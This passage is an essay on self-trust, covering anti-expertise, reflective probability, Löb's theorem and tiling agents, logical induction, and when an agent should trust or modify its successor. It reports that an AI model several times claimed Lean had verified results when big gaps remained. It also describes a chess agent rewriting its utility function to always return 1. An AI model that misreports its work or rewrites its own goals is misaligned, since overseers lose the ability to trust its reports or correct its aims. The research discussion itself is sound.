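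She can't keep both the opinion and the self-assessment if she knows what her opinion is. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that last night's recital went well, and knows that she does. Then "my opinion is wrong" amounts to "the recital went badly", so her credence in it is 0.1. If she raised that credence to 0.9 because of the evidence about her past opinions, she would no longer think the recital went well.

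Applying the doubt to a whole subject doesn't help much. If she has credence 0.9 in each of ten claims about her playing, she expects one mistake. Her credence that at least five are mistaken can't be above 0.2, because she would then expect more than one mistake. Egan and Elga prove bounds on how mistaken someone can reasonably think she is.

She can avoid the problem by having no opinion. The evidence concerns recitals she was confident about, so it gives her no reason to abandon a credence of 1/2. This doesn't work for G, because a credence of 1/2 also makes G false.

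In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) reads Egan and Elga as claiming that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. He denies that this holds for people like us and describes cases where the belief makes them more rational. The arithmetic does not rule this out, because it depends on the pianist knowing her own opinions. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that the recital went well, but credence 0.5 that she holds the opposite opinion. If she treats the two questions as independent, her credence that her opinion is wrong is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.5. People often lose track of what they think. Someone who believes that she is usually wrong about her own playing may ask a friend before she acts.

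A person who doubts her own judgment would still need to trust some source of judgment to support those doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, she risks incoherence because she is using her judgment to condemn her judgment.

### Slight uncertainty about one's own credence

Both problems ease if the agent is unsure what her own credence is. In a 2013 draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how little uncertainty is enough. They wanted a way around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem, which implies that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. If it did, one could write a sentence that is true exactly when its negation is true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013)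 gives two standard responses. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a separate language, and the other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The second response leaves a great many harmless sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

Christiano and his co-authors instead use a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences that contain a symbol for P. P is coherent if one can assign weights to the possible interpretations of the language so that P(φ) is the total weight of the interpretations that make φ true. They then ask how closely the probabilities P gives to sentences about its own values can match those values.

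P can't assign probability 1 to the exact values of all its own probabilities. If P(G) were 1/2 and P assigned probability 1 to this fact, it would also assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives another proof. Suppose P assigns probability 1 to a statement that one of its values lies in a given range if and only if that statement is true. Let H be true exactly when P('H') is below 1, where 'H' names H. If P(H) is below 1, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is, and therefore to H, so P(H) is 1. If P(H) is 1, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('H') is below 1, so P(H) must be below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

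The repair is to require certainty in one direction only. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

This is the reflection condition, and it forces P(G) to be exactly 1/2. G is the claim that P('G') is below 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, P would have to assign G probability 1, and if P(G) were above 1/2, P would have to assign G probability 0, so both cases are contradictory. The value 1/2 leads to no contradiction because the intervals in the condition are open, meaning they don't include their endpoints. P must assign probability 1 to P('G') lying between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but the condition doesn't require certainty about which side of 1/2 it falls on, so P can assign probability 1/2 to its being below.

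An observer who knew that P(G) was exactly 1/2 would still know that G was false. P's inaccuracy is 0.25 on G alone and 0.5 on G and not-G together, the same as for the coherent pianist, so the repair makes P no more accurate. It lets someone whose beliefs are given by P be coherent while knowing the values of P to any number of decimal places, provided that they don't know them exactly.

### What the proof delivers

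The proof that some P satisfies the condition has three steps, and the *Walkthrough* sketches them.

1. Take any coherent P₀ that is certain of the axioms of the theory in question, such as ordinary set theory. List every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b that is true of P₀.
2. Collect all the coherent functions that are certain of the axioms and of everything on that list. There is always at least one, and any mixture of two functions in the collection is also in it.
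3. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps whose outputs are sets. It implies that some P belongs to the collection made from its own list.

That P is certain of every true statement on its own list, which is what the reflection condition requires.

The proof shows that such a P exists but not how to calculate one. A later paper, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, shows that some reflective functions are computable in the limit, so a computer could produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right values. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities and refines them over time.

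The proof also doesn't determine which answer to give when several are acceptable. If a sentence is true exactly when its probability is above 1/2, the condition allows a probability of either 0 or 1. This is like Leap, where Bob can be certain of clearing the chasm or certain of falling.

A more serious limit is that a P satisfying the reflection condition can be right about its individual credences but can't be confident that it satisfies the condition in general. If it were certain of that general statement, one could derive a contradiction. Giving the statement a small probability and gaining confidence by conditionalizing doesn't work either. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* contains a proof that no coherent P can satisfy the condition and give any positive probability to the claim that it is both coherent and reflective, and conditionalizing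 can't raise a probability of zero. The same post reports, without a written proof, that a coherent P can be certain of its coherence and of a version of the reflection principle if it doesn't actually satisfy the original condition.

### Smoothing the map instead

Under FixDT, requiring the belief map b to be continuous guarantees a fixed point. For G, this means replacing the sudden drop at 1/2 with a slope. Suppose the pianist treats b as 1 up to 0.49, as falling in a straight line between 0.49 and 0.51, and as 0 from 0.51 upwards. The line crosses b(q) = q at 1/2, so she has the same credence in G as under the reflection condition.

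The two repairs leave her wrong about different things. With the smoothed map, she is wrong about how G responds to a whole range of credences. For example, at 0.495 the map gives G a probability of 0.75, although G would be true. The reflection condition doesn't require errors over a range, since P is right about every open interval that contains its value. In terms of the map, Kakutani's theorem lets her keep the sudden drop as long as every value from 0 to 1 counts as acceptable at exactly q = 1/2.

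A smooth map is sometimes correct. If Alice's boss reads her confidence from her face and makes small mistakes, her chance of promotion falls gradually as her credence rises, and it may be 1/2 when her credence is 1/2. G concerns the exact credence, so small mistakes in reading it can't make the map for G smooth.

Smoothing doesn't defeat the argument for incoherence, however. Suppose Alice's chance of promotion is 1/2 when her credence is 1/2, and falls s times as fast as her credence rises. If her credence is 1/2 + d, and her credence that she won't be promoted matches the chance that she won't, her expected inaccuracy over both propositions is

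1/2 + (1 + 2s − s²)d².

In the original Promotion case s is 1, so any move away from 1/2 makes her less accurate. Once s is above about 2.4, the bracket is negative and an incoherent pair does better. If the slope s is 50, as it is for the smoothed G, credences of 0.51 in promotion and 1 in its negation have an expected inaccuracy of 0.26, compared with 0.5 for the best coherent pair.

### Which repair suits which view

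On the consequence view, the agent should be incoherent about G. Uncertainty about her own credence doesn't help, because this view requires her to know it. Smoothing is acceptable only where the facts actually respond smoothly.

The learning view can accept the reflection condition as a limit on the evidence an agent can get about herself. Suppose a brain scan shows the pianist that her credence in G is exactly 1/2. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence falls to 0, so the scan result is no longer accurate. If the scan shows only that her credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, she can conditionalize and stay at 1/2.

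Konek and Levinstein's version of the fit view assumes that people know their own credences, which makes every coherent credence in G irrational. Konek and Levinstein already accept this result for Alice's extreme case. If they dropped the assumption, their state formula would allow a credence of 1/2. Carr points out that scoring beliefs in this way can favour ignorance of one's own credences. Suppose you are evenly divided about whether you will have a certain credence tomorrow. By your present weights, a credence of 1/2 on that question has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25, and certainty either way has 0.5. Yet whatever credence you have tomorrow, you would be more accurate if you were certain of it then. Carr calls this bizarre, but Konek and Levinstein would have to tolerate such ignorance to allow a credence of 1/2 in G.

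The fixed-point view is compatible with either the reflection condition or a continuous map, and without one of them it gives no answer about G. It is incompatible with the incoherent pair, because b(0.5) is 0.

*How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's method for handling truth to give some sentences a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1, instead of an exact probability. This avoids the contradiction, but a scoring rule for single credences can't score a range, so none of the four views could use this approach without a new measure of accuracy.

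The choice between incoherence and uncertainty depends partly on whether an agent can know its exact credence. People can't tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.5001, so for them the reflection condition requires less uncertainty than they already have. A program that stores its credence as a number could look it up, and would have to ignore the result to stay uncertain. For such a program, the choice is between coherence and self-knowledge. If only accuracy matters, it should choose self-knowledge, which gives an inaccuracy of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If it also has to draw conclusions from its beliefs, it has a strong reason to choose coherence, because the incoherent pair is more accurate only until the program infers from not-G that G is false.

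## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

A program that draws conclusions from its own beliefs may have to hand its decisions to a later version of itself that has thought for longer or runs on a faster machine. First, it needs to judge whether the later version's conclusions will be correct. The pianist could make this judgment about the examiner's letter because there were only two possible verdicts, and she could work out what she would conclude from each. A program can't do the same for a successor that thinks further than it does, because if it could list and check the successor's conclusions, it wouldn't need the successor.

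The successor may also have no new evidence but have worked out more of what follows from the same facts. Real programs and people can make this kind of progress because they are unsure of the results of calculations they haven't done yet. The theorem about the value of evidence doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes an agent with coherent credences, who is already certain of every logical truth.

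In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They argued that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, since an agent that could predict the successor's every action would already be as smart. The programmers of a strong chess program, for example, can't predict its moves but can still expect it to win. They added that the standard model of a utility maximizer leaves out this difficulty, because an ideal maximizer compares possible successors by working out in detail what each would do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to agents that rely on formal proof, which can show that all of a successor's actions will be safe without identifying any of them.

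### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check it. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, which turns "there is a proof of X" into a statement of arithmetic. A system T that includes basic arithmetic can therefore prove things about its own proofs. □X stands for "T proves X".

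Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts □X → X for every X, since it means only that if T proves X, then X is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can almost never prove this about itself:

If T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

The argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then X".

1. Given a proof of L, T could prove □L → X, because that is what L means. By checking the proof of L, it could also prove □L. Together these would give it a proof of X. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □X.
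2. Suppose T also proves □X → X. Then it proves □L → X.
3. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. By checking that proof, it can prove □L.
4. From □L and □L → X, T proves X.

If X is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □X → X is the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A program that turns down its own copy

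In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why Löb's theorem is a problem for an agent that acts only when it can prove the action will meet its goal. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors of its own design, so that the design repeats like identical tiles on a floor.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses the example of a program that can be asked whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. The action is taking the chocolate, and the safety condition is that no chain of successors leads to a program that refuses it.

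Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (Payor makes this precise by requiring every program in every finite chain of successors to take the chocolate.) Program A takes the chocolate, and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is good. If T's proofs are reliable, A is good. Now suppose someone shows A its own source code. To accept it, A needs a proof in T that

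for every program Y, □(Y is good) → Y is good.

Let N be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that N isn't good. But the line above applies to N as well, so T would also have to prove □(N is good) → N is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that N is good, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, A rejects an exact copy of itself.

An agent could accept successors that use a weaker formal system than its own. Given a system T, let T₁ be T with added axioms to the effect that whatever T proves is true, and let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁. A program that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T, but the program that uses T can't approve another like itself. Starting a hundred levels above T therefore allows only a hundred handovers. Starting from a system in which every numbered level is assumed to prove only truths doesn't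 help, because the first successor has to use some particular level, which limits how many handovers can follow. Each successor also reasons from weaker axioms than the last, although the reason for handing over was to get better conclusions.

### Asking for a proof at each handover

Payor's solution is to change the definition of a good program. Call a program certified if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is certified. The definition mentions itself only inside "T proves", which logicians know how to make rigorous. Program B takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the programs that T proves are certified. For B to accept its own copy, T has to prove that, for every Y,

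□(Y is certified) → □(Y is certified),

which is trivial. B also accepts A, and every successor that A would have accepted. Payor credits the idea to someone called Giles, who suggested it 13 years earlier.

He thinks it works because A needs a single proof, of fixed length, that all later proofs can be trusted, however long they are. B only needs to show that a proof will exist each time there is a new successor. One reader worried that a self-referring definition like this might have many solutions, as Bob's map does in Leap, so that B would distrust programs built on a different solution. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that T can prove all the solutions equivalent.

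B has gained no new confidence in T, however. It can prove that every future successor will come with a proof, but it can't infer that what the proof establishes is true unless it already trusts T. Payor gives the example of a program C that B can't approve. C accepts a successor when T proves that T proves that the successor is certified. If T is reliable, C accepts the same successors as B and is just as safe. But for B to approve C, T would have to prove □□X → □X even when X is "N is certified", and Löb's theorem rules this out for any reliable T.

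This kind of approval is also unsafe for some goals. Suppose the task is to press a button once, at any time. Adapting Payor's definition, we could call a program worthy of approval if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves is worthy of approval. Program D always hands over to an exact copy of itself, so D is worthy of approval if and only if T proves that it is. T can prove this equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it proves that D is worthy of approval, although no copy of D ever presses the button. Yudkowsky has called this kind of failure the procrastination paradox. A refusal of chocolate would show up after some finite number of handovers, but no finite number of handovers would show that the button will never be pressed.

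### Prices for unproved sentences

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid these difficulties. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that agents who reason this way would trust their successors. The reflection condition lets an agent know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but no algorithm can compute outright the probabilities that satisfy it. There is an algorithm for logical induction, though it is far too slow to use.

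Logical induction treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the logical inductor sets prices for a finite number of sentences, and a separate theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to compute its orders on day n grows no faster than some power of n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

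A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible at a given stage if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the theorem-prover hasn't yet ruled out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says that a market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The usual argument for coherent credences assumes a bookmaker who knows everything that follows from the agent's beliefs, whereas a logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers who can find their bets efficiently.

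Suppose each day's sentence is that a certain digit of π is 7, and each digit is too far along for any efficient program to have computed it by that day. If the price stayed at 50p, a trader could sell one share a day and make an average of 40p on each. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient program could detect, nobody can exploit a price near 10p. A logical inductor therefore learns to price these sentences at about 10p, even though each one is either provable or refutable.

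A computer can find prices that satisfy the criterion for any theorem-prover of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives every efficient trader a limited budget, combines their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined orders could gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

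Continuity also allows the market to price sentences about itself. Let G_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2", a dated version of the sentence on the pianist's card. If the price were 0.49 or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the theorem-prover to confirm the sentence, collect a profit of at least 51p, and repeat. If the price were 0.51 or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share, owe nothing when the sentence turned out false, and keep at least 51p each time. Neither can happen in a market that satisfies the criterion, so the price is between 0.49 and 0.51 on all but finitely many days. The same argument works for any narrower band around 1/2, so the price tends to 1/2.

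Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 1/2 and sell whenever it was 1/2 or more. It would gain at least 50p on each trade whatever the prices were, so no market could satisfy the criterion. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must place no orders at some price in between, and the market can settle at that price.

### The self-trust theorem

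The self-trust theorem concerns what an inductor believes about its own later prices. Take a sequence of sentences φ_n, one for each day, that an efficient program can generate. Let m be a later day, which depends on n, and let p be a probability. H is 1 if the inductor's price for φ_n on day m is above p by more than a small margin, and 0 if that price is p or less. Between these it rises in a straight line. If E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φ_n counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, then

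E_n(φ_n × H) ≳ p × E_n(H),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, on the supposition that its later price for a sentence will be above p, the inductor's present credence in that sentence is at least about p. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to its price on day m being above 0.8. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.4 to the sentence being true and the later price being above 0.8. It doesn't need to know what the later price will be. A related theorem is an averaged form of Reflection: today's price gets ever closer to the expected later price.

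To see why, suppose that on infinitely many days the left side falls short by at least 0.01. A trader could then buy a contract that pays φ_n × H and sell p contracts that each pay H, which leaves it with at least 0.01. If H turns out to be 0, the trader owes nothing. If H is 1, it sells a share in φ_n on day m for more than p. The contract it bought covers whatever that share eventually pays, and the money from the sale covers the p it owes. The trader keeps at least 0.01 each time, so it would exploit the market by repeating the trade. This closely resembles the bookmaker's argument for Reflection, except that an efficient program has to be able to carry out the bookmaker's strategy.

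Dorst and colleagues showed that trust in a source about one proposition at a time isn't enough for deferring to it on every decision. But the trader's argument still works if we replace φ_n with any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the payoff of a bet. That gives a version of Total Trust in the limit, so the inductor should be willing to let its later prices choose between bets for it. If X_a is the payoff of bet a, the expected payoff from letting them choose is about

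E_n(the highest of the later estimates E_m(X_a)).

The average later estimate for each option tends to today's estimate, and the average of the highest later estimate can't be lower than the highest of those averages. Suppose a hard claim in arithmetic has a price of 0.6 today, and the inductor expects its price after more thought to be either 0.95 or 0.05. If it has to choose between a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true and one that pays £1 if it is false, it expects 60p from choosing now and 95p from choosing later. It also expects its inaccuracy to fall from 0.24 to 0.0475. The inductor expects from thinking alone the same kind of gain that the pianist expected from the examiner's letter.

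### Where the guarantee stops

All of this holds only in the limit. If someone replaced an inductor's prices for the first trillion days with random numbers, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from a finite number of days. The theorem gives no useful guarantee about any particular day, including the day an agent has to hand over to its successor. Payor raises this problem in the comments on his post, asking why he should trust such probabilities on the safety questions that interest him.

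The theorem also compares an inductor only with a later stage of the same calculation. The inductor's later prices are mathematically defined, whether or not any machine computes them correctly. If a machine's memory developed faults, its actual later beliefs could differ from these prices, just as the tired pianist's credence differs from the one the letter supports.

The theorem also doesn't give an account of action. In the argument about bets, the payoffs didn't depend on who chose or on what anyone expected to choose. Demski and colleagues describe a problem where they do. An agent twice chooses a red or a green button. Someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second, but tells it each time whether it is making the first or second choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it will choose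 red on the other occasion is r, then red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so red looks better whenever r is above 2/3.

An agent that starts above 2/3 chooses red both times. If it faces the problem repeatedly, it will become almost certain that it chooses red, and it will be right. It trusts its later beliefs with good reason but still earns half of what it could. If it could fix its second choice in advance, it would choose green both times. So an agent may want to constrain its successor's choices even when it rightly trusts its successor's beliefs.

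### Theorems about leaving oneself alone

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when it has the opportunity. Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges each possible response to its situation by its original credences rather than its updated ones.

Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. If the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, no self-modification can be strictly better than not modifying itself, because it could have included the resulting behaviour in the original policy. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every response in advance, so there is no later self whose unpredictable choices the agent has to trust.

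Their main theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time. It has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification fixes the response to one other observation and can't force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Fixing a later response is worth as much as acting the same way outwardly when one would make that response anyway |
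| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the later response to one's own maximizing is worth at least as much as the best specific pair of present and later actions |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, but need not know which actions the rule will select |

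The proof compares fixing a later response with leaving it open. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that fixing the response is worth no more than the best specific pair of actions. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that this pair is worth no more than leaving the later response to the agent's own maximizing. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure ensure that the agent expects to maximize in this way if it isn't modified, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The two-button problem violates Action Coordination because red looks best by itself, but the best pair is green with green.

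Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a rather strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move you will make. Suppose an agent expects 0.7 from one later action and 0.6 from another, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its later calculation will go wrong and select the worse one. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69, so the agent would rather fix the better action now. The assumption rules out this kind of doubt, even though a limited reasoner should have it about a successor.

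They hope to replace the assumption with something based on logical induction, but there are two problems. First, an inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and the theory judges every action by the agent's original credences. Second, an inductor has priced only finitely many sentences by any given day, and a sentence that lists all its current prices is longer than any of them. The inductor therefore has no credences about its own complete states of belief, which an updateless agent would have to average over. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, so far unpublished, that adds constraints on the prices of long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further constraints would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

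Garrabrant has suggested strengthening the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), his first attempt at such a proof was wrong. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to make progress in another way. Its first step is easy to check. If the agent undervalues its own later maximizing by at most some amount (0.01 in the example above), its preference for modifying itself is at most the same amount, because the rest of the proof adds nothing to that bound.

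The note also argues that, for an agent that learns, the average of these gaps over time falls to zero. One version requires the probabilities of the agent's different choices to be independent, and another requires the agent to keep trying every combination of its actions. The longer proofs have not been peer reviewed, so they are weak evidence for now. Even if they are correct, an average that falls to zero still allows rare large gaps, and one might occur during an important handover.

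### Trusting a different reasoner

Demski has since turned to a more general problem, in which the agent and its successor need not be stages of the same calculation. The page *Abram Demski* on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second. Both update in the ordinary way, so the model avoids the problems of updateless choice.

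In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes two months of work with Anson Berns to translate Dorst and colleagues' results into this setting. Demski worked mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, which he asked to verify the results in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. He hadn't yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements, and had several times found big gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but a researcher still has to check that the theorem is the intended one and that its assumptions are reasonable.

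Demski also notes that the model's agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and that the model leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies. It therefore doesn't yet apply to cases like Bob's leap, or to a successor whose confidence affects its own success.

### What would show that self-trust is enough

The two-button problem shows that probabilistic self-trust isn't enough for every decision. The argument about bets suggests that, in the limit, it is enough when payoffs don't depend on who chooses. The question remains open for cases between these, where the agent's actions affect the results but its present and later choices don't need to be coordinated.

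A theorem could settle these cases favourably if it covered agents with limited computing power and the agent had some way to check its assumptions. The theorem would have to give a numerical upper bound, valid on a stated day, on how much the agent could expect to gain by fixing its successor's next choice. An unfavourable answer would be an example of an agent that satisfies the logical induction criterion and faces no coordination problem, but still keeps preferring, by more than some constant margin, to fix its successor's choices.

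Researchers could also test programs that learn by offering them, before each handover, the chance to give up some reward to set the successor's next action in advance. The most a program would give up measures its distrust, and researchers could compare that amount with what the successor loses when it chooses freely. The agent that expects 0.7 and 0.6 from its two later actions would give up at most 0.01. Whether that amount is sensible depends on how often its later calculation selects the worse action, which it can learn only by sometimes leaving the choice open.

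## Whether old or new beliefs should judge a change to one's own mind

An agent that trusts its successor because they reason alike loses that reason for trust when it changes how it reasons. The pianist has this problem if she trains herself to ignore her friends' praise. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.6 and would be 0.4 after the training. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, she would reject a move to 0.4 before the training and a move back to 0.6 after it, so her approval of either credence can't settle which is better.

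Judging a change by her present credences gives her some protection, because she will turn down a hypnotist who offers to make her certain of success, however pleased she would be afterwards. But it also discourages her from abandoning mistaken credences. With the Brier score, the penalty for moving without evidence depends only on the distance moved, so moving away from a credence produced by years of flattery is penalized as much as moving the same distance from one based on careful study.

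Blackwell and Drucker, who think people may simply correct a slip in their reasoning, compare this with a rule for intentions. Under that rule, a person's aims would be acceptable only if every intention she might form were the best way to achieve them, so nobody could criticise her for intending something foolish. The parallel isn't exact, because someone with a foolish intention can still use her credences to discover that another act would be better, whereas a mistaken credence is part of the calculation that is supposed to expose it. Their example of a drunk man is more helpful. He feels confident that he could drive home safely, but he lets someone else decide because he doesn't trust that confidence. His beliefs about driving and about his own reliability favour different verdicts.

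### Judging a habit instead of a belief

Blackwell and Drucker note that Lewis's argument about trust originally concerned methods for turning evidence into credences, not single credences. A person can compare two methods without knowing what credence either will produce.

Suppose the pianist's credence in passing goes to 0.9 when her friends praise a rehearsal and to 0.3 when they don't, and that they praise half of her rehearsals. Her diary covers 20 past auditions, ten with praise and ten without, and she passed six of each ten. Her average inaccuracy was the same in both groups:

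With praise: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

Without praise: 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33

A credence of 0.6 every time would have scored 0.24.

She has to use the beliefs she already has to learn anything about her next audition from this record. Suppose that before opening the diary she was 90 per cent sure that her reactions to praise were exactly right, and 10 per cent sure that praise is worthless and her chance is always 0.6. The record is about 150 times as likely if praise is worthless as it is if her reactions were right. Conditionalizing on it leaves her about 94 per cent sure that praise is worthless.

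| Expected inaccuracy at the next audition | React to praise | Ignore praise |
|---|---|---|
| If her reactions are right | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| If praise is worthless | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| By her credences before reading the diary | 0.168 | 0.24 |
| By her credences after reading it | 0.32 | 0.24 |

So she can use her old beliefs, together with the record, to justify a new habit. This is consistent with Greaves and Wallace's theorem that no plan beats conditionalizing, because her reactions to praise no longer match her conditional credences. Perfect conditionalizing would move her to about 0.617 after praise and 0.583 without it, but would improve on ignoring praise by only about 0.0003. She needs the training because she expects to keep reacting to praise as before, even after learning from the record.

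*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) makes a similar point about artificial agents. An agent can't use forecasts to evaluate a more accurate model of the world, because its forecasts come from the model it already has. It has to learn the better model from its history.

Looking back works for the pianist because her habit of reacting to praise doesn't affect how she reads the diary. It works less well for a gambler who thinks that a losing run makes a win more likely. If his betting system has lost 20 times in a row, he takes this as a reason to expect success, and further losses encourage him. He needs to change how he learns from records, but he would judge that change using the same faulty habit.

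### Checking a gauge against itself

The diary also helps because the judges decided who passed. If the pianist had recorded only whether she thought she had played well, her record would have looked much better.

Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example of this problem in 2000. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to believe so. In the version the philosopher Barnett discusses, she can't see into the tank or remember whether she has filled it recently. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the tank is at the level shown, and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days she has recorded no errors and infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping.

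Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism. Kallestrup explains in *Bootstrap and rollback* that reliabilists think people can know things through a reliable process without first knowing that it is reliable. If Roxanne knows the fuel level in this way each day, it is hard to say which of her later steps is wrong. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects more theories than Vogel thought.

Conditionalization shows why Roxanne's record is worthless as evidence. Suppose she gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that the gauge is always right and 0.5 to the hypothesis that its needle stops at random on one of five marks. Her check is certain to favour the gauge on either hypothesis, so ten checks leave her credences unchanged. Comparing the gauge with a dipstick would test it, because a random needle would match the dipstick only one time in five. A single match would raise her credence that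 the gauge is always right to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

Barnett would forbid any appeal to a questionable source, even on questions other than its own reliability. Cohen's solution, in *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016), is that people are justified in believing perception is reliable before they test it. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue against a blanket ban on using a source to support belief in its own reliability, and think modest restrictions are enough.

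A complete ban seems too strong, since a faculty's outputs can be evidence that it is unreliable. If the pianist marks the same recording twice without recognising it and her marks are far apart, she has learned from her marks alone that they are unreliable. Matching marks would show much less, because she could have made the same mistake both times.

Her approval of her own credences is like Roxanne's record. Anyone with coherent credences would approve of them under a proper scoring rule, so her approval is no evidence that her present credences are accurate, or that the ones she would have after retraining would be.

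### Three ways to value a changed future

An artificial agent that can rewrite its own program also needs a way to evaluate the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, an ordinary action and either the policy it will follow next or the utility function it will have next. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of a step k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is below 1.

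They compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present goals, but forecasts the future as if it would keep its present policy whatever it changed. A realistic agent uses its present goals and forecasts what its changed self would do. If u is utility, V is the value of the steps after the next one, and E averages over what the agent might observe, the values of an action are

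Hedonistic: E[u_next + γ · V(present policy)]

Ignorant: E[u_present + γ · V(present policy)]

Realistic: E[u_present + γ · V(next policy)]

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the highest possible discounted total is 10. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.5 per step while it is trying to win, and would average 0.1 per step by its original utility function once it stopped trying.

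| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, because it foresees that it would play worse and it still cares about winning. Foresight alone isn't enough, since Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent would make the change even if it foresaw how its behaviour would change.

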